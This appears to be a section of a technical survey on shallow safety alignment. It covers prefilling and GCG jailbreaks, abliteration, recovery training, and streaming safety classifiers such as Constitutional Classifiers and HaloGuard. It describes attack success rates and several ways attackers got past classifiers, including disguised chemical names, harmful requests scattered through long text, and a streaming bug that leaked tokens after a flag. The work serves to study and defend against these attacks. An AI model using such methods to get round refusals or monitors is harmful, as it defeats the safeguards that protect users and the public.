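An attacker who cannot prefill the response can still try to make a harmful opening more likely. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string to add to the request. The search needs the model's gradients, and therefore its weights. GCG usually targets a short agreeable opening, because a few tokens are much easier to optimise for than a complete harmful answer.

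The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. The search raises the first factor, and in a model with shallow alignment the second factor is already high. If the second factor is 0.6, raising the first from 0.001 to 0.5 raises the product from 0.0006 to 0.3. If the model usually returned to a refusal, the second factor might be 0.01, and the same search would raise the product to only 0.005.

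Qi and colleagues measured a 36.5% success rate for GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own test set and 65.6% on AdvBench. Each figure is the average of the three best of ten runs, because the search sometimes fails.

### Training on recovery examples

Ordinary safety data contains no responses that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal, so Qi and colleagues made some. Each training example starts from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They cut h off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with r. The resulting text switches abruptly from the harmful answer to the refusal, often in the middle of a sentence.

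The value of k is random. Half the time it is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, so about a quarter of all the safety examples start with more than 50 harmful tokens. The training minimises

Loss(θ) = α · E[ −log P_θ(r | x, h_≤k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log P_θ(y′ | x′) ]

where x′ stands for a harmless request and y′ for the original model's answer to it. The first term covers only the tokens of the refusal. The harmful beginning is there as context, and the model gets no training to write it. The second term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to what it was. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 256 triplets. They got the refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat itself and the harmful answers from a copy whose safety training they had undone by fine-tuning.

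The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. The sampling attack tries many settings for how the model picks its tokens and keeps the most harmful response.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
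| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test might not reveal whether the model had started to refuse innocent requests. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a version of Gemma 2 9B given the same kind of training. It refused 12.8% of the prompts in XSTest, which sound harmful but are not, compared with 14.0% for the original model.

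### What recovery training did not fix

GCG still succeeded on nearly one request in five. It can search for another string that works on the retrained model, and the training did not include such strings.

Fine-tuning on harmful data also remained an effective attack. After training on 100 harmful examples, the recovery-trained model had an attack success rate of 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. With backdoor poisoning, the rates were 80.0% and 90.9%. The recovery-trained model held up much better under harmless fine-tuning. Training on dialogue summarisation raised its attack success rate to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. Recovery training is therefore useful against accidental damage but weak against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

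The prefilling tests were also limited to openings of at most 40 tokens, well within the 1 to 100 used in training. Zhang and colleagues tried 500 tokens on the recovery-trained Gemma, which then refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set. They describe the result as an arms race in which training only moves the point of failure further into the response. But the original Gemma refused at most 1.3% at that length, so some of what the model learned in training carried over to much longer openings. *SafeThinker* (2026) likewise found that existing defences quickly became less effective as the prefilled text grew longer.

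Recovery examples of this kind also put the harmful text only at the beginning of the response. Lyu and colleagues, whose attack places a harmful passage after a proper refusal, propose training against harmful text at any point. For each request, their method inserts short harmful passages at random places in a refusal, picks the version that the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. They report better resistance to their own attack and competitive results against prefilling, and they call the method an initial implementation.

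### Why examples in the prompt fell short

Another defence, which needs no training, is to put examples of good behaviour in the prompt. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried two kinds of example on nine open models, with six prefilled tokens.

In the simpler version, each example showed a harmful question followed by a plain refusal, which did little. According to a keyword judge, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose in five of the nine models, including from 73.1% to 88.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. According to a model judge, the rate for that model barely changed (22.9% against 22.3%), so the apparent harm may only reflect how the responses were worded. The examples probably failed because they demonstrate how to begin a response, and the attacker has already written the beginning.

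The other kind of example opened with agreement, then switched to a refusal with a word such as "however", much like the text in recovery training. On Llama-3.1-8B, these examples lowered the rate to 2.9% by the keyword judge and 0.6% by the model judge. All nine models improved on AdvBench, though Mistral 7B's rate fell only from 92.5% to 83.7%.

The defence was less effective in other tests. On SorryBench, another set of requests, the keyword judge's rate for Vicuna-7B fell only from 76.4% to 75.8%. Combining prefilling with an existing jailbreak prompt also weakened the defence. With a more varied set of these examples, the model judge's rate for Vicuna-7B rose from 10% under prefilling alone to between 72% and 78% under the combined attacks. The examples also made most of the models refuse many harmless requests, and larger models did no better.

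This defence has a more basic problem for open models. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine controls the prompt as well as the start of the response, so they can leave the examples out. The defence makes sense only where a company adds the examples itself and customers cannot remove them.

### Prefilling newer open models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test so far, covering 50 model set-ups from six developers and 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each opening. Their main test set was ClearHarm, which contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction. Two model judges rated each response, and an attack counted as successful only if both rated the response as substantially helpful.

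An attacker who could try every opening succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for almost all of the large recent models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. The exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%. These figures count a request as a success if any of 115 attempts worked, which makes even a weak attack look strong. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful response to 83% of requests, so prefilling added relatively little, but most of the other large models gave far fewer harmful responses without it.

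With five attempts, the best single kind of opening for each model still succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and over 90% of requests to several other models. Across six recent models, a generic agreeable phrase, the standard example in earlier work, had an average success rate of 19.6%, compared with 73.7% for the most effective kind of opening. A test that uses only the generic phrase would therefore make these models seem much safer than they are. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

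In reasoning models, the attacker can write the start of the chain of thought instead of the answer. Several models then produced harmful instructions in their reasoning but refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks, which is reasonable for open-weight models because the attacker can read everything the model writes.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B resisted this better. Openings placed in its reasoning succeeded on 25% of requests, but when the attacker skipped the reasoning and supplied the start of the answer, the attack succeeded on at least 99%. This fits the earlier finding that the smaller GPT-OSS model settles on a refusal gradually as it reasons, which it can't do if the reasoning is skipped. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the larger model's accuracy on a mathematics test, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on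 the opening. An opening written specifically for GPT-OSS kept the reasoning, succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points.

People who have a model's weights can also edit them to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with these "abliterated" models, which gave harmful responses to between 78% and 98% of requests, roughly the same as prefilling with every opening available. A model judge preferred the prefilled responses for GPT-OSS but the abliterated model's responses for both Qwen models. Making an open model resistant to prefilling would therefore block only one of several ways to get harmful responses from it. The study relied on automatic judges and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

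### Later ways of teaching recovery

Zhang and colleagues also used the assistant-turn marker from their classifier experiment to restore refusals without training. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the program copies the response, adds the marker to the copy, and has the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original response. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of requests even after 500 harmful tokens. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and it works only where the operator controls decoding.

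Reasoning models often have to recover from a flawed chain of thought. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 the first 200 words of reasoning from a fifth, less safe model. The average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. Reasoning from a safer model raised the share, for example from 36% to 64% in one 7-billion-parameter model.

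The RECAP training method uses reinforcement learning. For some harmful requests, the model has to continue from another model's unsafe reasoning, and for some harmless ones, from reasoning that leans towards an unnecessary refusal. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model scores well on these requests only if it abandons the reasoning it was given.

For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the training compares their rewards. The advantage of response i, which determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages its tokens, is

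A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four responses continue from the same unsafe reasoning, and one recovers and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.73 for the response that recovered and −0.58 for each of the others. Training applies these advantages only to the tokens after the supplied reasoning. Because RECAP supplies the harmful opening, the model gets feedback on what it writes after one, which ordinary reinforcement learning rarely provides.

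Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. With RECAP, safety scores were on average 12.3% higher on plain harmful requests and 21.0% higher on jailbreak prompts, and helpfulness was 7.8% higher on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Performance in mathematics did not suffer. Including harmless requests matters because a model trained only to override unsafe reasoning could score well by refusing everything. The reasoning supplied in the tests came from a different model than the one used in training, so the result does not depend only on recognising one model's style.

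*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses supplied reasoning of this kind in half of its training data and also penalises mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer. Because it generates the flawed reasoning for training and testing by the same procedure, its prefilling results are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to take on a safe role instead of repeating stock refusals. For most of the base models tested, prefilling raised the attack success rate much less after this training than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the rate still rose.

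## Classifiers that stop a response while it is being generated

Recovery training relies on the model to return to a refusal. A company can also run a streaming classifier, a second program that scores the response as the model writes it and stops the response if it turns harmful. A prefilled opening is less useful against this classifier, because the score depends on the text and not on who wrote the first tokens. Like examples in the prompt, the classifier protects only models that a company runs itself.

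### The stopping rule

After each token, the classifier computes a score s_t between 0 and 1 from the response so far, and in some designs from the prompt as well. Generation stops at the first token where the score reaches a threshold τ:

t* = min { t : s_t ≥ τ }

If no score reaches τ, the response runs to its end-of-sequence token. Whether it stops early depends only on its highest score. A response with one score above τ and 600 very low ones still stops, because the program has to stop or continue before the later scores are available.

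A conventional moderation classifier reads the finished response and gives it a single score. The company can show the text as it is generated and withdraw it afterwards, when the user may already have copied it, or it can hold back the whole response until the check is over. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait 12 seconds for a 600-token response.

Rerunning a conventional classifier after every token is wasteful. For a 600-token response, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 600 = 180,300 tokens in total. A classifier that works from left to right can store its intermediate results, as a language model does in its key-value cache, and process each token only once.

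### Stopping too early and too late

Every classifier misses some harmful text and flags some harmless text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes two errors that streaming adds. The classifier may stop a response that would have stayed harmless, or it may stop a harmful one only after the user has seen some of the harm. A sentence about what someone needs to make a compound can lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure, and the classifier can't tell which from the first few words.

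The classifier is more likely to wrongly stop a harmless response if it is long, because each token is another chance for the score to cross the threshold. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of pushing the score over the threshold, the classifier would wrongly stop 0.6% of harmless responses with 600 tokens and 5.8% of those with 6,000. Real scores are correlated between neighboring tokens, so the increase is less steep.

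The second error depends on the distance between the start of the harm and the stop. Suppose that harm begins at token 120 and the score crosses the threshold at token 150. If the program shows each token as soon as it has passed the check, the user sees tokens 120 to 149, which makes 30 harmful tokens. The program can instead hold back the latest 40 tokens. When the stop comes, the user has seen only the first 109 tokens and none of the harmful ones. With harm starting at token o and a hold-back of H tokens, the number of harmful tokens shown is

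max(0, t* − o − H)

Holding back text delays it for all users, including those with harmless requests. At 50 tokens per second, a 40-token buffer delays the text by 0.8 seconds, and a response shorter than 40 tokens appears all at once when it is complete. The buffer also has to be long enough for the classifier's slowest detections. If a classifier usually needs 30 tokens but sometimes needs 70, a 40-token buffer would still let 30 harmful tokens through in the slow cases. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for companies that cannot accept any leak on the most severe topics.

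A lower threshold reduces the lag but stops more harmless responses. Classifiers in the main designs learn to predict different things from an unfinished response, which largely determines how good this trade-off can be.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published version, which was built around a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about restricted and permitted content. For example, the rules restrict purifying restricted chemicals but permit explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote requests for every category, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks and added a pool of ordinary harmless requests.

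The system has two classifiers. One reads the request, and the other reads only the response as it appears. The output classifier is a language model with an extra layer that computes a score at every token. Let c be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and let p_k be the score after k of its N tokens. The training loss is

Loss = λ · L_text − Σ_{k=1}^{N} [ c · log p_k + (1 − c) · log(1 − p_k) ]

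where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which the researchers kept as a regulariser with weight λ. The same label c applies to every prefix, even if the harm comes only in the last paragraph. The score is therefore a forecast of how the response will turn out. If an opening occurs in ten training responses and seven of them become harmful, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.7. A forecast can stop a response before any harm appears, but it also puts the three harmless responses at risk.

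In deployment a stop is final, so Sharma and colleagues wanted p_k to be the highest score up to token k. Training on this running maximum from the start was unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a gradient. They began with each token's own score and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

#### Results with human attackers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 took an active part. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants worked for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

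A fault in the streaming software made one report seem successful. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response, so H in the formula above was as low as −128. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this leak, which depends on the whole delivery system.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers.

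On a sample of the participants' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a safety-trained model without classifiers. Adding the input classifier lowered this to 2%, and then adding the streaming classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction came from the input classifier, which runs before the model writes anything, although the streaming classifier might have caught many of the same attacks if it had been added first.

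A second version, aimed at chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It reduced the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations and required 23.7% more computation.

#### Did the classifier stop the text early enough?

The automated tests of the second version mainly scored complete outputs, so a response counted as blocked even if the classifier flagged it only on the last line. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.70%. If the output classifier had blocked a response, they cut the text at the token where the score first crossed the threshold. A model judge compared the remaining text with an unguarded model's answer and rated 117 of these shortened outputs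 as harmful, which means the system stopped the text too late in 1.17% of all attempts.

Adding this 1.17% to the 3.30% that the system never blocked means that at most about 4.5% of attempts could have given the user harmful text, a third more than a test on finished outputs would suggest. The 1.17% may also understate how often the output classifier acts too late, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the input classifier had already stopped. Sharma and colleagues don't give the rate for the remaining attempts.

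### The successor

A classifier that reads only the response can miss harmful content that is recognizable only alongside the request. In further tests, attackers got the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words, which only someone who knew the request could decode. Others got a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through a long, otherwise harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both weaknesses and a system that addresses them. Disguising text in this way also gives the attacker less accurate answers. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, although neither used a disguise that depended on the request.

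The new system uses an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then scores the response in small batches of new tokens, keeping the request in context. To save computation, a lightweight first stage checks all traffic, and a more compute-intensive second stage reads only the exchanges that the first stage flags. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there triggers the second stage rather than a refusal.

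The first stage that takes the least computation is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations the guarded model already computes as it generates text. The researchers estimate that a probe for the open model Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

For the probe, Cunningham and colleagues also changed how training treats harmless openings. If one of two responses with the same opening later becomes harmful, an ordinary loss pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the opening, even though nothing in it is harmful yet. They first average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, which evens out isolated spikes, and then weight the loss at token t by

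w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where z_t is the averaged raw score before its conversion into a probability. A score of −4 corresponds to a probability of 1.8% and a score of +4 to 98.2%. If both occur in the same harmful response, the token with +4 has about 3,000 times the weight. The probe can thus rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost and raise its score when the harm arrives. In a harmless response, the same weights put nearly all of the penalty on the most confident false alarm, which is the one that would have stopped the text.

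The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Added compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
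| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, and Anthropic puts the final system's extra computation at about 1%. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 independent attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person are not independent, which further weakens the comparison. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the programme did find some for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

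Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than before. That figure compares the new 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which was for a different set of classifiers. The new rate is about a third lower than the older design's rate in the table, and two of the other systems refused less than the final one.

### Labels for single words in the Streaming Content Monitor

A developer can label the harmful words themselves instead of giving every prefix the label of the whole response. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built the Streaming Content Monitor this way in *From Judgment to Interference*. They first tested a classifier without such labels, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained to classify finished responses. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful responses that it flags (recall), averaged 92.8 over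 the harmful and harmless classes. When it had to judge every prefix as if it were complete, the score fell to 78.6. Most of the drop came from harmless responses, 37% of which it now wrongly flagged, while it still caught 98% of harmful ones.

FineHarm, the monitor's training set, has 29,000 pairs of requests and responses. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, Li and colleagues labelled content words such as nouns and verbs as harmful, and function words as harmless. This is crude because it labels harmless nouns as harmful when they appear in a harmful sentence. They also tried comparing the word probabilities of safety-trained and uncensored models, and asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words, but judged both results to be worse.

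During training the network has two outputs. One scores each token, and the other scores the whole response from its last token. The loss combines the errors of both with a third term that keeps them consistent. If r is the score for the response and m is the highest score of any token in it, the third term is

L_logic = −log(1 − r + r · m)

The consistency term expresses the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. With r = 0.9 and m = 0.2 the loss is 1.27, because the network scores the response as harmful but no token in it as harmful. With m = 0.95 the loss falls to 0.05. The term barely penalizes the opposite mismatch, so the word labels have to correct a response with r = 0.05 and m = 0.95. Without the consistency term, the F1 score of the 7-billion-parameter monitor fell from 97.5 to 96.1, and that of a smaller one from 97.9 to 92.5.

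In use, the monitor relies only on the token scores. It counts the tokens whose score exceeds a threshold and stops the response when the count reaches k. Raising k increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. A children's service might choose a small k, and a customer-service chatbot a larger one.

The count never goes down, so false counts could become a problem in long responses. If the monitor wrongly counted one in every 1,000 harmless tokens and k were 5, a response of 600 tokens would almost never reach the limit. A response of 10,000 tokens would collect ten false counts on average and nearly always reach it.

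The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and it stopped more than 80% of these responses within the first 30%. A typical harmful response in the data has about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. These figures don't measure how much harm the text already contained. The harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly over the responses, so some will usually have appeared before the monitor stops the response.

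### A guard that judged the request instead of the answer

A classifier that sees the request can do well on many tests without using the response. Lenin and colleagues found this in their model HaloGuard 2.0, a small open-weight classifier from Astroware AI. It reads the request and scores every token of the response, and it reuses the constitution of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which classifies only requests.

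In HaloGuard 2.0's training data, the tokens of a harmful response are labeled "safe" before the onset of harm and "unsafe" after it. The score is meant to show whether harm has already started, whereas the score in the 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers forecasts whether it will. Qwen3Guard-Stream, another open classifier, uses a definition between these two. Its developers sampled continuations from every prefix of a harmful response and looked for the earliest prefix from which most continuations were unsafe. That prefix is close to Young's harm horizon, the point where the harmfulness of a response is settled.

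Labels that mark where harm begins are of little use if it always begins in the same place. In the first training set, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. The models that wrote them tended to comply without a harmless introduction. On such data, a guard can achieve a low loss by predicting from the request whether the response will be harmful and repeating that prediction at every token.

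To test whether the guard did this, the researchers built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays harmless. The guard correctly flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, flagged both in 45.8%, and flagged neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless response, though a guard that read the responses and made ordinary mistakes should sometimes do so. On the harmful responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began.

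An early alarm of this kind looks like good performance in a test that measures only how soon the text stops. Such alarms also account for some of the false alarms. In an intermediate version of the model, more than a third of false alarms occurred within the first three tokens, before the response had any content to judge.

The researchers then generated 106,043 corrective responses, pairing each safe response with an unsafe one to the same request. The same model wrote both, so that the guard could not tell them apart by style. About half of the unsafe responses begin harmlessly. The researchers trained a copy of the guard on all these responses and averaged its weights with the original's, which raised the mean F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and reduced false alarms from 1,465 to 912. The guard now stops a response if one score reaches 0.975 or two consecutive scores reach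 0.70.

Part of this improvement may be specific to the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues based the topics of the corrective data partly on the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks, although they removed copies of the test items. Averaging also brought back some of the shortcut. In an earlier round, the averaged model detected 47.6% of harm that began partway through a response, compared with 72.6% for the corrected copy. The corrected copy scored 4.7 points lower than the averaged model on the benchmarks, where harm that starts late seems to affect the score less.

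The output classifier of 2025 never saw the request, so it could not take this shortcut, but an exchange classifier can. The consequences are limited when the classifier screens for weapons of mass destruction, since few people mind if a safe answer to a dangerous request gets cut off. The consequences are more serious for a general guard, which also has to let through a nurse's question about overdoses and the model's careful answer to it.

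### Use in current frontier models

Streaming classifiers have been part of Anthropic's products since Claude 4. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, they are always on in its API. When one stops a response, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as cyber harm, and the text already sent remains in the response. A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. After a classifier refusal, customers have to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or the classifier will keep refusing. They can also have the request sent automatically to another Claude model.

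Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, depends on these classifiers more than earlier models did. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5 because it is open to the public. Those safeguards include classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that keep the main model from responding. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains Fable's filters using the two papers on Constitutional Classifiers.

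Anthropic deliberately set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for previous models, so the classifiers block some harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones. It also started with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the release, and has been working on narrowing it since. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never fell back on another model. That leaves up to 5% that did, compared with 0.05% of queries refused in the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a session can contain many queries and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, blocks the same kinds of risky exchange, but Anthropic now allows it to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

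OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it.

### What these designs assume about the order of text

All of these systems guard models that generate text from left to right, and several of their parts only work if the text arrives in reading order and doesn't change afterward.

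| Design choice | What has to be true of the text |
| --- | --- |
| Scoring each new token once and storing the intermediate results | Everything to the left is complete and final |
| A running maximum, or a count of harmful tokens that never falls | The words that raised the score are still in the response |
| An onset that separates safe from unsafe tokens | The harmless part exists before the harmful part |
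| Averaging 16 scores, or requiring two high scores in a row | Tokens written one after the other are neighbours in the text |
| Holding back the last 40 tokens | The text before them will not change |

LLaDA does not generate text from left to right, but it keeps the tokens it has committed. Its decoder may place the end of a harmful instruction before the beginning, so a classifier has no left-hand prefix to score, but any word that triggers the classifier will remain in the final response. DiffusionGemma can also replace tokens it has already accepted within a block. On the arithmetic problem described earlier, a classifier that used a running maximum of its scores would have counted the two discarded answers as well as the final one. If a harmful word appeared for one step and was then replaced, this classifier would stop the response even though no user could have read the word.

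Stored intermediate results are also hard to update when a word is replaced. In HaloGuard 2.0, 18 of the 24 layers compress all the text they have processed into a fixed-size state. The guard can't remove a single replaced word from that state, so it would have to process the text again from the point of the change.

Block decoding restores both conditions between blocks, since finished blocks appear in reading order and stay fixed. A company could then apply an ordinary streaming classifier to each finished block before showing it, which would delay the text by the time it takes to generate a block. To judge an unfinished block, the company would need a classifier that can read partly denoised text. The written constitution and the checks of the request and the finished response need no such change, because they don't depend on the order in which the model filled in the words.

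## Where refusals form in diffusion language models

An autoregressive model generates tokens in the order they appear in the response, so "the first few tokens" has only one meaning. In a diffusion language model, the phrase can mean either the tokens committed in the first few denoising steps or the tokens near the beginning of the text. In the earlier example of an eight-token refusal, the diffusion model committed the final full stop at step 2, before it committed the comma after "Sorry" at step 3.

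An autoregressive model fixes tokens in order, so it fixes the token at position i at step i. In a diffusion model, the step at which each token is fixed depends on the decoder's choices during generation, so a refusal could depend on the step, the position or both.

When a diffusion model generates freely, it mostly fills early positions in early steps. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, gave LLaDA's chat version 50 prompts, drawn from a harmless set and a harmful one, and had it write 128 tokens in 32 steps. The average position of the newly committed tokens rose almost in a straight line with the step number, and the line was nearly the same for harmless and harmful prompts. Dream and MMaDA also tended to work from left to right. Decoding in short blocks would produce a similar line even in a model with no left-to-right preference. Either way, to separate early steps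 from early positions, researchers have to choose the decoding order themselves or fix tokens in the sequence.

### KL divergence by denoising step

Jeung and colleagues adapted the KL divergence measurement of Qi and colleagues, using 150 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of requests and responses with safety labels. LLaDA's base version, which has no safety training, wrote a harmful response to each prompt. The researchers then uncovered each response one token at a time, in an order they chose, and compared the base version's prediction for the next token with those of two safety-trained models, LLaDA's chat version and its successor, LLaDA 1.5.

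Let i_k be the position uncovered at step k, and let S be the set of the k − 1 positions already visible. The divergence at step k is

D_k = Σ_v P_trained(y_{i_k} = v | x, y_S) · log [ P_trained(y_{i_k} = v | x, y_S) / P_base(y_{i_k} = v | x, y_S) ]

This is the autoregressive formula with the visible set y_S in place of the prefix. If the order runs from left to right, the two formulas are identical.

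The team used three orders: left to right, most confident prediction first, and random. In all three, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell sharply.

The random order is the most informative because every step is equally likely to uncover any position. If the divergence depended only on position, its average would be the same at every step. The average fell in later steps, so the cause must be something that changes from step to step, which is the amount of harmful text in the model's input. After ten steps, the row contains ten tokens of a harmful response. LLaDA's network receives only the prompt and the row, not the step number, so an early step can matter only because the row is still nearly empty.

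Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, offer an explanation that fits this collapse. Safety training teaches the model to produce a refusal from a fully masked row, with no harmful tokens in the row at any step. LLaDA's fine-tuning includes partly masked rows, but when the target is a refusal, the visible tokens come from that refusal. A row that contains part of a harmful answer is therefore new to the model, just as a harmful opening is new to an autoregressive model trained on ordinary safety data.

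The measurements cover only the LLaDA family, and as with autoregressive models, a large divergence doesn't prove that the model would refuse.

### Moving one phrase through the response

Wang and colleagues describe a diffusion counterpart of shallow alignment, which they call shallow-step alignment. In a model with this weakness, safety depends mainly on the tokens committed in the earliest denoising steps, even if those tokens are not at the beginning of the response.

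They first looked at where refusals arise without any intervention. For the chat versions of LLaDA and Dream, they recorded the step and position at which "sorry" and "can't" were most often the model's top prediction. Both words were concentrated in the first 8% of steps and the first 2 to 8% of positions, which are roughly the third to the tenth positions in a 128-token response. Refusals therefore form at both early steps and early positions, so this result doesn't show which of the two matters.

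The researchers then fixed a phrase in the row before denoising began and varied its position. This kept the timing constant, since a phrase fixed then acts like one committed at the earliest possible moment. They tested a short refusal and a compliance phrase that agreed to the request and introduced a list of steps. Each phrase had the same wording at every position. The requests came from StrongREJECT, and the responses were 128 tokens long. The table shows the attack success rates.

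| Model and fixed phrase | No phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA chat, compliance | 1.29% | 93.93% | 71.88% | 51.12% | 38.34% | 29.71% |
| Dream chat, compliance | 1.92% | 74.12% | 31.63% | 20.45% | 5.11% | 5.11% |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.26% | 7.67% | 16.61% | 35.14% | 35.46% | 41.85% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.45% | 10.86% | 24.60% | 35.78% | 48.56% | 60.38% |

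Both phrases had the most influence at the start of the response. In LLaDA, they still had a large effect three quarters of the way through, where the compliance phrase raised the chat version's rate to 23 times its normal level and the refusal halved the base version's rate. In Dream, the effect depended much more on position. By the middle of the response, the compliance phrase raised Dream's rate by only about three percentage points, and a refusal at token 96 barely lowered the base version's rate.

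Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens committed early in generation substantially affect safety, whatever their position in the response. Their data support this well for LLaDA but only weakly for Dream. Dream was adapted from an autoregressive model, which may have left it more sensitive to the opening of the response, but the two models also differ in their training data.

In a diffusion language model, unlike an autoregressive one, a phrase in the middle also affects the text before it. In one example, the base version of LLaDA filled the gap to the left of a fixed refusal with a line that introduced the refusal as a chatbot's possible reply.

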